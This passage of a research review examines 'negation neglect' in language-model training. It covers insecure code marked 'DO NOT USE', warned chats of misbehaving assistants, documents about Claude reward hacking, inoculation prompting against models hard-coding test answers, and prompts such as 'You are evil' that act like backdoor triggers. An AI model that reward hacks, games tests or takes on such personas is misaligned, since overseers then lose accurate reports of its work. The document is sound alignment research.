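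Training one set of editors took about 190 GPU-hours, or 12 hours on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A developer would have to repeat this for every new label, base model or LoRA configuration. Penman, an independent researcher and the paper's only author, tested the method on a single model with eight billion weights and only with LoRA. The margins of error come from reshuffling the documents, not from training new editors, so they don't measure how much the outcome varies between sets of editors. One variant, trained with the two distributions swapped in the KL formula, scored between 90 and 94% on all four sets, which is some evidence that the main result wasn't due to chance.

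The method also solves only part of the original problem, because the model still doesn't read the label. A person or another program has to identify the false documents and send them through Goggles. That is easy for an SDF corpus written by a researcher, but much harder for a web page that quotes a hoax in one paragraph and reports accurate news in the next. Since Goggles applies one status to a whole document, a developer would have to split such a page before training on it.

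## Training on behaviour marked as forbidden

Many labels in training text mark behaviour as forbidden rather than claims as false. A security tutorial may show a vulnerable function under the words "do not use", and a safety researcher may put a warning above a transcript of an assistant behaving badly. If models treat these warnings the same way as the labels on the false claim about Sheeran's medal, they will learn to write the vulnerable function and imitate the assistant's bad behaviour.

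The distinction between local and distant denials doesn't apply directly to behaviour. Insecure code is a demonstration and can't be negated by inserting a "not", so a warning about it has to be a separate sentence, like a distant denial. The closest equivalent to a local denial is a demonstration of the opposite, such as secure code, or a plain statement that the model never behaves that way.

### Insecure code under a warning

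In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) finetuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, on several kinds of text about security flaws, each mixed with clean code. He then asked the models to write new code, such as database queries and login functions, and counted how many outputs contained the relevant flaw.

| Training text | Outputs with insecure code |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 16.7% |
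| Insecure code, no label | 83.3% |
| Insecure code marked "DO NOT USE" | 76.7% |
| Prose explaining the flaws, no code | 33.3% |
| Passing references in fiction and news | 23.3% |
| Extra examples of secure code | 10.0% |

Enkhbayar concludes that the warning gave essentially no protection, because the difference between 83.3% and 76.7% was not statistically significant. The paper doesn't state how many outputs these percentages are based on. All six match whole-number counts out of 30 outputs per model (5, 25, 23, 10, 7 and 3), but another percentage in the same results, 12%, does not.

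If the sample was 30 outputs per model, the two models differed by two outputs. The 95% confidence interval for the warning's effect then runs from a reduction in insecure code of about 27 percentage points to an increase of about 14. Unlabelled training raised the rate by 67 points, so the warning could have prevented as much as two fifths of that increase. A non-significant result means only that the data are compatible with no difference. To show that two rates are equivalent, one must rule out every difference large enough to matter. Even if the true rates here were identical, showing that they are within 10 points of each other would take roughly 300 outputs from each model.

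The original model produced 5 insecure outputs, and the model trained on code marked "DO NOT USE" produced 23. That difference is far too large to be chance in the sampling, so the training did make this model write more insecure code. The model trained on prose about the flaws produced 10, but a difference that size from the original would happen by chance fairly often (p ≈ 0.23).

Every output from the model trained on warnings contained warning text, including the outputs without the flaw. This differs from the experiments on factual claims, where models dropped the label and asserted the claim. The model may therefore have learned what the training text showed, that insecure code comes with a warning, without becoming more likely to write such code when no warning is present. Preventing the model from writing the warning and counting the flaws again would show whether it still writes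 insecure code without it.

### Shared features

Enkhbayar's explanation is that models represent describing a flaw and committing it in the same way. He looked for evidence in a different model, Gemma-2-2B, using a sparse autoencoder. This tool breaks a model's activations into thousands of "features", each of which tends to respond to one kind of content. A feature associated with code execution had a strength of 150 to 180 when the model produced insecure code, with or without a warning, and below 20 when it produced secure code. A probe trained to recognise insecure outputs without a warning also recognised all the insecure outputs with one.

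This overlap doesn't show that the model failed to understand the warning. The model was writing insecure code in both cases, so a feature that tracks insecure code should be active in both. A person who reads a warning about a flaw also has to think about the flaw. Showing that the model treats the two cases identically would require evidence that nothing else in its activations separates them. A probe trained to tell labelled code from unlabelled code would be a more direct test.

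The overlap could still help explain the training result. If the same features are active in both cases, an update that makes the code more likely after a warning will tend to make it more likely elsewhere. Enkhbayar reports that switching off four related features while the model was writing left the rate of insecure code at 88%, whereas finetuning with them switched off reduced it to 0%. This fits the idea that the features matter more for learning the behaviour than for producing it afterwards, though it is a single small experiment.

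### Chats with a warning on top

In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne and colleagues generated chats in which an assistant misbehaves, and began each with a warning that the model should not produce such responses. They trained on these chats as plain documents, not in the format a chat model uses for its own conversations. They then asked three sets of questions: some close to the misbehaviour in the training data, some on everyday safety, and some from earlier research on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas.

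After this training, Qwen3-30B-A3B misbehaved about as often as it did when trained on the misaligned chats as positive examples. The effect seemed strongest on questions close to the training data. Mayne and colleagues did not see it in every model, whereas every model they tested came to treat the labelled factual claims as true.

One possible reason is that behaviour requires an extra step. A model that has absorbed the Sheeran story can simply repeat it, but to copy a badly behaved assistant it has read about, it must also treat that assistant as a guide to its own conduct. A plain document gives it less reason to do so than a conversation in its own chat format would. Some models may take this step more readily than others. Training on the same warned chats, once as plain documents and once in chat format, would test this explanation.

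### Documents that describe behaviour without showing it

Training a language model on statements about a behaviour can change how the model behaves, even when the text contains no examples of that behaviour. In a preliminary report from Anthropic, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied reward hacking, or scoring well on a task by exploiting how it is graded instead of doing what was intended. They wrote two sets of synthetic documents. One describes Claude, Anthropic's model, as often reward hacking, and the other describes it as following the user's intent and never reward hacking. Neither set contains examples of reward hacking, and related words are about equally frequent in both.

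The researchers finetuned pretrained models of several sizes on each set, then gave them tasks that tempted them to cheat, such as writing a glowing review of a phone with known problems. In the largest model, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after the documents about a cheating Claude, and fell to 3.5% after the other set. In a version of Claude Haiku, it rose from 4.1% to 7.2% after the first set and fell to 2.9% after the second. Two of the other models didn't follow this pattern. One didn't hack more after the first set, and the smallest didn't hack less after the second.

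"Claude never reward hacks" is a local denial, and most of these models hacked less after training on it. Both sets of documents mention hacking equally often, so exposure to the idea alone can't explain their opposite effects. This is evidence that plain statements about behaviour work much as local denials of facts do, though hacking fell by only about one percentage point from a low starting rate. The documents also describe what Claude does instead, so they are closer to corrections than to bare denials.

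As a side effect of training on the documents in which Claude never cheats, the largest model reasoned about maximising its reward in 2.2% of responses, up from 0.5%. Hu and colleagues think this is because some of those documents described following the user's intent as the best way to maximise reward. The model apparently learned that Claude cares about reward, although the documents mentioned reward only as a reason to behave well.

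Later training removed much of the effect. Models attempted the most serious behaviour, overwriting the code that grades an answer, in at most 0.09% of cases, a peak reached after only light training on answer formats. After realistic rounds of the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, the rate fell back to about zero, though smaller shifts in subtler forms of reward hacking sometimes survived. The experiment also used 92 to 150 million tokens of documents, several times as many as a typical SDF run.

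No condition used a distant denial. Researchers could test one by taking the documents about a cheating Claude and adding a notice to each saying that everything in it is false. If models neglect denials of behaviour as they do denials of facts, the rate in the largest model should still rise to nearly 9.1%.

### Inoculation prompting

So far, framing sentences have done little to stop a model from learning what they frame. Inoculation prompting also uses a framing sentence, but it often works. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) starts with training data that teach both a useful skill and a bad habit. In one dataset, every solution to a Python problem passes the test shown in the prompt by hard-coding the expected answer. The researchers add an instruction to each training prompt asking for code that passes only that test, finetune the model on the unchanged solutions,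 and evaluate it without the instruction.

Models trained this way hard-coded less and solved more problems correctly than models trained on the same solutions without the instruction. With two of the four instructions, Qwen-2-7B solved more problems than before finetuning, although every solution it had trained on cheated. The method also reduced flattery of users who gave wrong answers in mathematics, reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, and abusive replies on Reddit. Its effect can depend on small changes in wording. Telling the model to "behave as if" the user's solution were correct reduced flattery, but changing "behave" to "respond" made the instruction much less effective.

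Recent models show larger effects on hard-coding. Africa and Holmes (*Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, 2026) finetuned three open models with 27 to 32 billion weights and tested them on new problems without the inoculation prompt. The variant they used also trains on clean examples, so the gains are not due to the prompt alone.

| Model | Hard-coding without inoculation | With inoculation and clean examples | Same model when asked to hard-code |
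|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 96.3% | 4.9% | 75.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 98.5% | 5.3% | 80.1% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 87.1% | 5.7% | 80.9% |

The same method worked less well elsewhere. OLMo's flattery rate barely changed, and its average harassment score rose from 8.8 to 20.3 out of 100.

Anthropic uses inoculation prompting to train Claude. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic study in which the technique reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75 to 90% during reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own attempts at tasks.

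Wichers and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by removing the pressure to learn the habit. If a model already hard-codes when asked, training on hard-coded answers under that request has little left to teach it. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) expresses this idea mathematically. Let $p_{\text{normal}}$ be the probability, before finetuning, that the model gives a certain response to an ordinary prompt, and let $p_{\text{asked}}$ be the probability when the prompt also requests the behaviour. The request accounts for

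$$A = \log \frac{p_{\text{asked}}}{p_{\text{normal}}}$$

of what training would otherwise have to supply. Suppose a model would produce a particular cheat once in 1,000 attempts normally and half the time when asked. Then $A$ is about 6.2, and the loss on that response drops from 6.9 to 0.7 before training begins.

This account predicts that inoculation prompts work best when they strongly bring out the behaviour before finetuning. In four cases, Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between how strongly a prompt brought out the behaviour and how well it worked as inoculation. In a fifth, none of the prompts made the original Qwen-2-7B hard-code before finetuning, yet some still worked. That model hadn't been trained to follow instructions, so it may have learned to respond to the prompt early in finetuning. Even so, the result shows that a prompt can work as inoculation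 even if the model doesn't follow it at first.

### Tying behaviour to a fixed prompt

Inoculated models have usually learned the bad behaviour, and a suitable prompt brings it back. Tan and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained models on insecure code under a prompt calling the assistant malicious and evil. The models behaved well by default, but the prompt "You are evil" easily brought out broad misbehaviour. Prompts about writing code, including "You write secure code", also did so to some degree.

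Models in two studies tied the behaviour to the words of the training prompt more than to its meaning, so a prompt with a different meaning could still trigger it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on data giving it the persona of Adolf Hitler, under the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, most of the inoculated models almost never gave their name as Hitler, while models trained without inoculation did so 31% of the time. When the training prompt was restored, the inoculated models gave the name nearly every time. They also gave it at substantial rates under the prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters", though the rates varied widely between training runs. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar result using an invented token as the label, where negating the prompt often still brought out the misbehaviour.

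If so, an irrelevant sentence might also work, as long as it appears in every training example but not in the test. Riché and Warncke attribute part of inoculation's effect to this difference between training and test, as Africa and Holmes note. In most of their setups, fixed but irrelevant prompts suppressed some of what the model learned, sometimes including the skill the researchers wanted to keep. Varying the wording of an inoculation prompt usually restored that skill, but often restored the bad habit too. Riché and Warncke could not say how large this part of the effect is.

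It is unlikely to be the whole effect. Wichers and colleagues also trained with unrelated instructions, such as a ban on writing code in C#, and these worked much worse than requests for the bad behaviour.

### Whether the two are one phenomenon

In the forum essay that compared negation neglect to a leaky backdoor, Ivanov argues that inoculation prompting has the same weakness, because a model can learn the bad behaviour without learning to limit it to prompts that contain the added sentence. Ivanov acknowledges a difficulty with this argument, since the failure is nearly complete for false stories but only partial for inoculated behaviour.

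Part of the contrast comes from comparing the most striking results on each side. Ivanov points to a reinforcement learning experiment in which inoculation cut reward hacking from 79% to 37%, still far above the 0.2% rate before training. Negation neglect is also weaker after shorter training. But a label that prevents about half of the increase in reward hacking is still much more effective than one that reduces the rise in belief by about 4%.

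Mayne reconciles the two differently, and suggests that a framing sentence limits how far training spreads to other behaviours, but not how well the model learns the trained behaviour. Inoculation against insecure code stops a model from developing generally malicious opinions, but the model may still get better at writing insecure code. Negation neglect concerns the trained claim itself. This view would also explain why the warned chats had their strongest effect on questions close to the training data, and why the warnings seemed to help a little on other questions.

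The hard-coding results count heavily against Mayne's view as a general rule. Hard-coding was the trained behaviour and the test used new problems of the same kind, yet the rate fell from above 87% to about 5%. A weaker version of the view fits better, in which framing limits what a model does by default but not what it can do. When asked to hard-code, Qwen did so 31.5% of the time before training and 75.6% after inoculated training, and OLMo's rate rose from 40.1% to 80.9%. Gemma's rate fell, but it already complied 96.9% of the time before training. However, the belief rate also measures what a model says by default, so the weaker version doesn't explain why labels on false stories fail.

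A better explanation may be that training has to change the model's predictions more after one kind of sentence than after the other. "The following story is false" barely raises the chance that the next words will be about Ed Sheeran winning a sprint, so training has to supply nearly all of the story. A request to hard-code the answer already makes hard-coding likely. The toy model from the discussion of training rewards shows how much this could matter. In that model, training raised the probability of a claim after a disclaimer from 0.1% to 90%. If nine tenths of that rise also applied without the disclaimer, the probability there reached 78%. If a request has already raised the starting probability to 50%, the same calculation gives only 0.7% without the request.

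So a single mechanism can produce both near-total neglect and very effective inoculation, which supports Ivanov's claim that they are one phenomenon. Two other results also fit this mechanism. Wichers and colleagues found that longer training, which strengthens negation neglect, sometimes weakened inoculation. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reports that adding clean examples without the prompt, the fix that the essay borrowed from work on backdoors, substantially reduced the unwanted behaviour while preserving more of the wanted skill.

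Two results on false claims suggest that framing can stop a model from learning the trained claim itself, as well as limit spread to other subjects. The only disclaimer that reliably worked for Slocum and colleagues was an instruction to pretend that the claims were true. In the other result, a description of the claim in a masked user message kept models from believing it at all. Both methods are close to inoculation prompts for facts.

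### An experiment that could decide

Existing studies can't settle the question because they change too many things at once. Warnings usually forbid a behaviour without making it more likely, and inoculation prompts usually do the opposite. The warned chats were also plain documents, so the model would normally train on the warning as well as the chat, whereas inoculation puts its sentence in a prompt.

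A decisive experiment would vary what a sentence means separately from how strongly it brings out the behaviour. Researchers could train several models on the same hard-coded solutions, giving each model a different prompt sentence that is always masked from the loss. Some sentences would request hard-coding and others would forbid it, and each group would include sentences that make the original model hard-code often and sentences that hardly ever do. A prohibition can make the model hard-code often if it includes a detailed example, such as a hard-coded solution introduced as the kind of code never to write. An unrelated sentence would show how much of any improvement comes just from removing a fixed prompt at test time, and further models trained with constantly varied wording would check that estimate.

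After training, the researchers would remove the sentence and measure hard-coding on new problems and misbehaviour in unrelated areas. If Mayne's original reply is right, hard-coding will be about equally common whatever the sentence was, and only the unrelated misbehaviour will vary. If the effect depends on how much the model has left to learn, hard-coding will be rare after any sentence that strongly brought it out before training, even a prohibition. If prohibitions fail to prevent hard-coding however strongly they brought it out before training, models have a specific difficulty with negative labels, and the comparison with inoculation does not hold.

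The same design would work for Sheeran's medal. Some prompts would ask for an article about his victory and others would warn against believing one, each in a vague and a detailed version. The masked description already suggests what the detailed request would do. The detailed warning would be more informative, because it would contain everything the model needs to predict the story, along with a statement that the story is false.

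## How models handle negation in text they are reading

Language models have long mishandled the word "not", so negation neglect could be ordinary poor reading that also affects training. If so, a model should also believe the false story when it reads the documents in its prompt, even though they label the story as false. It should learn least from the kinds of denial it reads worst.

### From BERT to current models

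Tan and Blanco (2026), in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, trace the problem to BERT, an early model that fills in missing words. Ettinger showed in 2020 that BERT mostly ignored negation when filling a blank. Kassner and Schütze argued in the same year that pretraining doesn't teach negation well enough. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, report that later studies found some models of this type respond to negation when they have enough context.

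*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) summarises a 2023 study by Truong and colleagues, which tested the text-generating models GPT-neo, GPT-3 and InstructGPT on six negation benchmarks. Larger models were no more sensitive to negation than smaller ones, and were sometimes less sensitive. Only finetuning on instructions helped.

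Newer models handle negation better on some tasks than on others. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested reasoning from general rules that allow exceptions. Models that scored above 90% overall usually handled negation well, but GPT-4o models scored at or below chance on some kinds of inference when the prompt contained no examples.

Yoon and colleagues report much worse results. They found models still answering "Madrid" when asked what is *not* the capital of Spain. They inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into questions about facts, logic and images from six benchmarks, then checked whether each originally correct answer changed. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its answer in about 40% of cases and GPT-5.6 Luna in 52%. Models repeated an answer more often when they were more confident in it, although knowing the answer should make it easier to avoid.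 When they changed it, they nearly always chose something of the right type, such as another city.

Some of these failures may occur because the questions are odd. People rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain, so a model that answers "Madrid" may have treated "not" as a mistake. The researchers checked that the questions were grammatical and unambiguous, but such questions can still be unnatural.

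### What "not" does inside a model

Zhou and colleagues looked for the cause in prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". They paired 648 of these prompts with versions without the negation, and compared the probabilities of two candidate answers, such as "frog" and "mammal". Six open models gave the right answer the higher probability in 92 to 97% of the positive prompts but only 45 to 58% of the negated ones.

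A score near 50% resembles guessing, but it is well above the 5% or so that a model would get if it ignored "not" and kept preferring "frog". In 95 to 98% of the pairs, adding "not" shifted the probabilities towards the right answer, though often by too little to change which answer came first.

A model processes text in layers, where components called attention heads carry information between positions in the text. In Llama-3.1-8B, early layers bring information about "not" to the position of "amphibian". Around layer 14, attention heads send a combined representation of "not an amphibian" to the end of the prompt, where it favours words such as "mammal". Around layer 17, other heads push the answer back towards words that usually accompany "amphibian". When the researchers disabled attention in the later layers, accuracy on negated prompts rose to 64–69%. They chose the best cut-off for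 each model using the same prompts they measured accuracy on, so the gain is probably somewhat overstated.

The researchers conclude that models mainly construct a meaning for "not Y", and to a lesser extent suppress Y. In more than 80% of examples, the middle layers promoted words related to the negated meaning, such as "solid" for "not a gas". They suppressed words related to Y in more than 30% of examples. The test for both figures was lenient, since an example counted if even one related word was among the top ten in any of the layers examined.

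Yoon and colleagues give suppression a larger role. In their main test model, Gemma 3-12B, negation weakens the attention heads that retrieve "Madrid" and strengthens others that retrieve the general category of cities. It also activates neurons that promote an alternative such as "Paris". These neurons tend to promote the same alternative whatever the original answer was, so the model can fail when that alternative is the answer it should avoid.

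The two accounts may differ because the tasks differ. "Not a gas" leaves a few natural alternatives that a model can represent directly, while "not the capital of Spain" leaves thousands of cities. Both studies find that the model detects the negation but often responds too weakly. In one attention head that Yoon and colleagues examined, the share of attention on words such as "Spain" fell from 36% to 9% when the model avoided the original answer, but only from 38% to 17% when it repeated that answer.

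Training can make a model respond more strongly to negation. Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma to shift further from its original answer the more confident it had been in that answer. The share of answers that changed under negation rose from 58% to 97% on held-out questions from the benchmark used in training, and from 47% to 85% on the other five benchmarks. General ability scores barely changed.

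### "Incorrect" and "not correct"

English can also express negation with a prefix or suffix, as in "unlikely" or "careless", which linguists call affixal negation. Hasan and colleagues compared how 29 models handle affixal negation and "not". In a typical item, the model reads that Savir must be at the party, then answers the question "Is it incorrect that it is probable that Savir will be at the party?" or the same question with "not correct". The researchers count "No" as the right answer to both.

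The models averaged 52.3% with "incorrect" or "invalid" and 33.6% with "not correct" or "not valid". Some of the most capable models had the largest gaps:

| Model | Accuracy with prefix | Accuracy with "not" | "Yes" answers with prefix | "Yes" answers with "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 77.6% | 13.7% | 9.9% | 75.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 17.5% | 23.5% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1% | 20.8% | 10.0% | 66.4% |
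| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.7% | 59.1% | 31.1% | 17.1% |

A model that scores 13.7% on yes-or-no questions is consistently giving the opposite of the expected answer, not guessing. In ordinary English, "Is it not correct that...?" often invites agreement, an ambiguity that Hasan and colleagues acknowledge. A model that read the question this way would answer "Yes" where the researchers expected "No". So would a model that overlooked "not", and accuracy alone can't distinguish the two. I expect most of the gap comes from the ambiguity, because models that handle "incorrect" well seem unlikely to miss a plain "not". The gap might also be smaller with step-by-step reasoning, which the researchers turned off where they could.

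Tan and Blanco tested which kinds of negation are most useful in further training. They gave models a sentence from Wikipedia and trained them to predict whether the next sentence contained a negation. BERT-large's score on CondaQA, a reading test about negation, rose from 46.8% to 50.1% when the negations in training were prefixes or suffixes such as "un-", but only to 48.3% when they were single words such as "not".

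The variety of negating words in the training sets may explain the difference better than grammar does. The affixal set contained 167 different negating words. The single-word set contained only 36, and "not" alone made up 42% of its examples. Without the extra training, BERT scored almost the same on affixal questions (47.0%) as on single-word ones (46.9%), so there is no evidence that affixes were easier for it to process.

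"It is incorrect that Ed Sheeran won the 100m gold" would be worth testing in training because it puts the denial and the claim in one sentence but keeps the claim's wording affirmative. If models learned the denial from "Sheeran did not win" but not from this sentence, the affirmative wording would matter more than the distance between the claim and the denial.

### Denials further away in the prompt

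No published experiment appears to vary the distance between a claim and its denial within a prompt. The closest is the "do not mention" test by Mann and colleagues, which put up to 1,024 tokens of filler text between the instruction and the answer, but its prompts contain no claim to deny. The abstract describes the forbidden word's rebound as growing with longer filler. However, the main measure compares each filler length with the longest, so it is close to zero at the longest length by construction.

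Other studies put the denial close to the original statement and measure how much that statement still influences the model. In *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, Ding (2026) gave models pairs of sentences such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." The prompt then continued "To confirm, the meeting is on", and Ding measured the odds of "Thursday" against "Monday". In a control, the first sentence was about a dinner on Thursday, so the model still read the word "Thursday".

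In eight of nine models, the corrected statement multiplied the odds of the old day by about 2 to 10 compared with the control (a rise of 0.6 to 2.3 nats in log-odds). A model can still answer correctly after such a rise. If the odds of "Thursday" were 1 to 1,000 in the control, a tenfold rise would make them 1 to 100, and the model would still almost always output "Monday".

The old day can persist because a model reads from left to right. A later correction can't change how the model has already represented "Thursday". It only adds information that later tokens can use. In three of the models, the old day reached the answer directly from the original statement. In the other six, it reached the answer through later text, including the correction itself.

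Deleting a falsehood from a conversation works better than retracting it. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) studied conversations whose earlier turns had pressed models towards false claims. Resets and retractions that left those turns in place restored normal behaviour in only 2 of 14 combinations of model and dataset, while deleting the turns did so in all 14. Some of this difference may come from the social pressure in those turns, not just the false claims. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) examined answers that went wrong after a user rejected a proposal, and found the rejected material in about 60% of them.

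The amount of outdated text may matter more than its distance. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a stream of updates to a set of values and asked for the latest values. Accuracy fell towards zero as overwritten values accumulated, even though the latest ones came just before the question. Telling the models to ignore earlier input helped little. In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026), earlier information interfered with later information more than the reverse in all 39 models tested.

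Models can also react too strongly to a retraction. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) asked ten open models to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. They then withdrew the statement that gave one candidate priority. The models chose correctly 93.1% of the time when this changed the right answer, but only 46.7% of the time when the same candidate also had the highest score and should have kept the place. Having the models write a brief reason first raised the second figure to 74.5%. On one of the three other tasks, models did worse when the answer should change, so they don't always overreact. Still, models that readily drop a conclusion when a later message removes its support can respond to a distant denial.

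### Why poor reading doesn't explain negation neglect

The older failures involved local negation, the form that works in training. Models that misread "not" in a short question still mostly learn "Ed Sheeran did not win" from finetuning. They also mostly reject the labelled stories in context, with a belief rate of 15.3%. Both results count against the poor-reading explanation.

The 15.3% belief rate in *Negation Neglect* is an average over six claims, so it could hide a serious reading failure on one of them. If the model completely rejected five claims, its belief in the sixth could have been as high as 92%. The model could also have rejected Sheeran's medal from earlier knowledge, without using the warning. Slocum and colleagues found that models can point out a disclaimer when asked whether a document is trustworthy, which makes this less likely, but separate in-context results for the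 invented Brennan Holloway would be better evidence.

The two failures also happen at different times. When a model misreads "What is not the capital of Spain?", the negation is in the prompt but has too little effect on the answer. When a finetuned model says that Sheeran won, the prompt contains no warning to misread, so a model that reads prompts perfectly could still make this mistake.

The two problems may overlap in the finetuned model's "dentist" answers to fill-in-the-blank questions about Holloway. These answers look like the result of the late-layer shortcut that Zhou and colleagues found, in which a familiar association overrides "not". Disabling the same attention heads in the finetuned model would show whether the errors share a cause.

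A more direct test would be to finetune two versions of Gemma on negated documents, the original and the one that Yoon and colleagues trained to respond more strongly to "not". If poor reading of negation contributes to negation neglect, Yoon and colleagues' version should end up with a lower belief rate than the original.

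## How people take in negated and labelled statements

Mayne and colleagues write that no careful human reader would finish one of their negated documents believing that Ed Sheeran won a gold medal. Psychologists have studied readers who are less careful or are interrupted. In these experiments, people read short statements, learn that some are false, and answer questions after the text is gone. A finetuned model also answers without seeing the label. But people in these studies usually see each statement once or twice, while the model trains on thousands of documents about one claim.

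### Labels outside the statement

Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, tested a disagreement between Descartes and Spinoza. Descartes held that people first understand a statement and then accept or reject it. Spinoza held that understanding a statement includes accepting it, and rejecting it is a further step. The researchers compare the mind to a library. Descartes's librarian tags fiction red and nonfiction blue, so a book with no tag hasn't been read yet. Spinoza's librarian tags only the fiction, which saves work, but a new novel looks like nonfiction until it is tagged. Both librarians give the same answers if they have time to finish, so the researchers interrupted people before they could finish assessing a statement.

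In the first study, 35 students believed they were learning Hopi vocabulary. A computer showed them statements containing nonsense words, such as "A twyrin is a doctor", and a few seconds after most statements, the word "true" or "false" appeared. On some trials, a tone sounded just after this label and the students had to press a button. Later they answered questions such as "Is a twyrin a doctor?" by choosing "true", "false", "no information" or "never seen".

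In the second study, twenty women (two of whom the researchers later excluded) watched videos of smiling men, each labelled as showing true or false happiness. The interruption was harder than in the first study, because the women had to judge whether a tone was high or low.

| Study and label | Correct without interruption | Correct with interruption |
|---|---|---|
| Statements labelled true | 55% | 58% |
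| Statements labelled false | 55% | 35% |
| Faces labelled true | 60% | 65% |
| Faces labelled false | 65% | 35% |

Interruption made students worse at remembering that a statement was false, but not that it was true, as Spinoza's view predicts. Students correctly identified 35% of the interrupted false statements, but this doesn't mean they believed the other 65%, because they had four answers to choose from. They called interrupted false statements true 33% of the time, up from 21% without interruption, though the rise narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.067). Without interruption, students mistook false statements for true about as often as they mistook true ones for false (21% and 22%), so they showed no general bias towards belief.

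The study with faces also varied whether the label came before or after the face. The order made no detectable difference, and Gilbert and colleagues suggest that people can't take information in as false even when they know beforehand that it's false. The evidence for this is thin, because each woman saw only one interrupted false face with the label first and one with the label last. That gives 18 answers of each kind, so a true difference of 30 percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed.

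In *You Can't Not Believe Everything You Read*, Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993) tested whether such mistakes affect decisions. People read crime reports in which some statements were labelled false, then recommended a prison sentence. Some readers were distracted by also having to search for the digit 5 in numbers moving across the screen. They recommended an average of 5.83 years when the false statements excused the crime, and nearly twice as long when the false statements made it look worse. Undistracted readers recommended averages of 6.03 and 7.03 years in the same two cases.

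### When "false" is informative

In a paper also called *Believe It or Not*, Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) argued that Gilbert got his result because his statements were uninformative when false. Learning that a twyrin is not a doctor, for example, tells a reader almost nothing about twyrins. The reader can only remember the original statement with a "false" tag, and an interruption may prevent the tag from being attached. But someone who learns that "This person owns a television" is false can form an impression of an unusual, perhaps bookish person, and doesn't need the tag.

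The researchers showed 20 students photographs of people, each with a statement labelled true or false. Interrupting the students made them misremember false statements as true, but only when knowing that a statement was false revealed little about the person, as with "This person drinks tea for breakfast". When it revealed more, interruption did no detectable harm to their memory of the statement. The difference between the two kinds of statement was large for such a small sample (η² = 0.36, meaning it accounted for roughly 36% of the otherwise unexplained variation).

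A second experiment, with 16 students, tested what people think of right after reading a statement. After reading one such as "This person thinks that things turn out for the best", the students had to decide quickly whether a string of letters, such as "optimist", was a word. They took 626 milliseconds on average if the statement was labelled true, 698 if they didn't yet know whether it was true, and 721 if it was labelled false. If understanding a statement meant accepting it, the students should have responded as quickly after unlabelled statements as after true ones.

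However, the "false" label did not speed up responses to "pessimist". It seems to have weakened the original idea without immediately bringing its opposite to mind.

Background knowledge also protects readers. Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2009) repeated Gilbert's procedure with 36 students and real facts. For false statements on which students had only weak beliefs, such as "Toothpaste contains sulfur", interruption cut accuracy from 55% to 45%. For statements they already knew to be false, such as "Soft soap is edible", accuracy fell only from 83% to 79%. The smaller drop fell just short of statistical significance (p ≈ 0.06), so knowledge may reduce the effect of interruption without removing it.

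In another experiment, with 38 students, Richter and colleagues dropped the labels and used only statements that people had firm beliefs about. Accuracy was 82% with or without interruption. It made no difference whether the students were trying to remember if the statements were true or just to memorise them. The researchers conclude that readers routinely check what they read against what they know, with little effort.

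Slocum and colleagues saw a similar pattern in language models, where disclaimers helped mainly against egregious claims. But the students with weak beliefs lost only 10 percentage points of accuracy, and only when something interrupted them. The models faced no comparable interruption.

### Memory or guesswork

An interrupted reader who can't remember a label has to guess. Someone who tends to guess "true" will then get more of the true statements right, even with equally poor memory for both labels. Suppose a reader recognises a statement, remembers its label with probability $d$, and otherwise guesses "true" with probability $g$. The chances of a correct answer are

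$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{true}) = d + (1-d)\,g, \qquad P(\text{correct} \mid \text{false}) = d + (1-d)(1-g)$$

With $g = 0.7$, an interruption that lowers $d$ from 0.6 to 0.3 reduces accuracy from 88% to 79% on true statements and from 72% to 51% on false ones. Accuracy falls more than twice as much on false statements, even though the interruption damages memory for both equally.

Gilbert and colleagues anticipated an objection of this kind. When students saw statements that had not appeared before, they mistook 8% of them for false statements and only 3% for true ones, so they had no general habit of guessing "true". Unsure students might also have answered more slowly after an interruption, but these students did not. However, people may guess differently about a statement they recognise than about one they have never seen. Memory for "true" labels showed no drop, but each student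 saw only two interrupted true statements. If the answers are treated as independent, the data are compatible with a fall of up to about 11 points, which is enough to cover the 9 points in the example.

In *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims*, Nadarevic and Bell (2024) used a fuller version of this model in a preregistered study of 208 people. Participants read 60 claims about invented brands, such as that a jam was made without additives. Most claims carried a badge marking them as true or false, and the rest had none. Most badges read "true" for one group and "false" for the other. The researchers estimated separately how well people recognised each claim, how well they remembered its badge, and how they guessed.

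| Group | Memory for "true" badges | Memory for "false" badges |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly true claims | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Mostly false claims | 0.61 | 0.57 |

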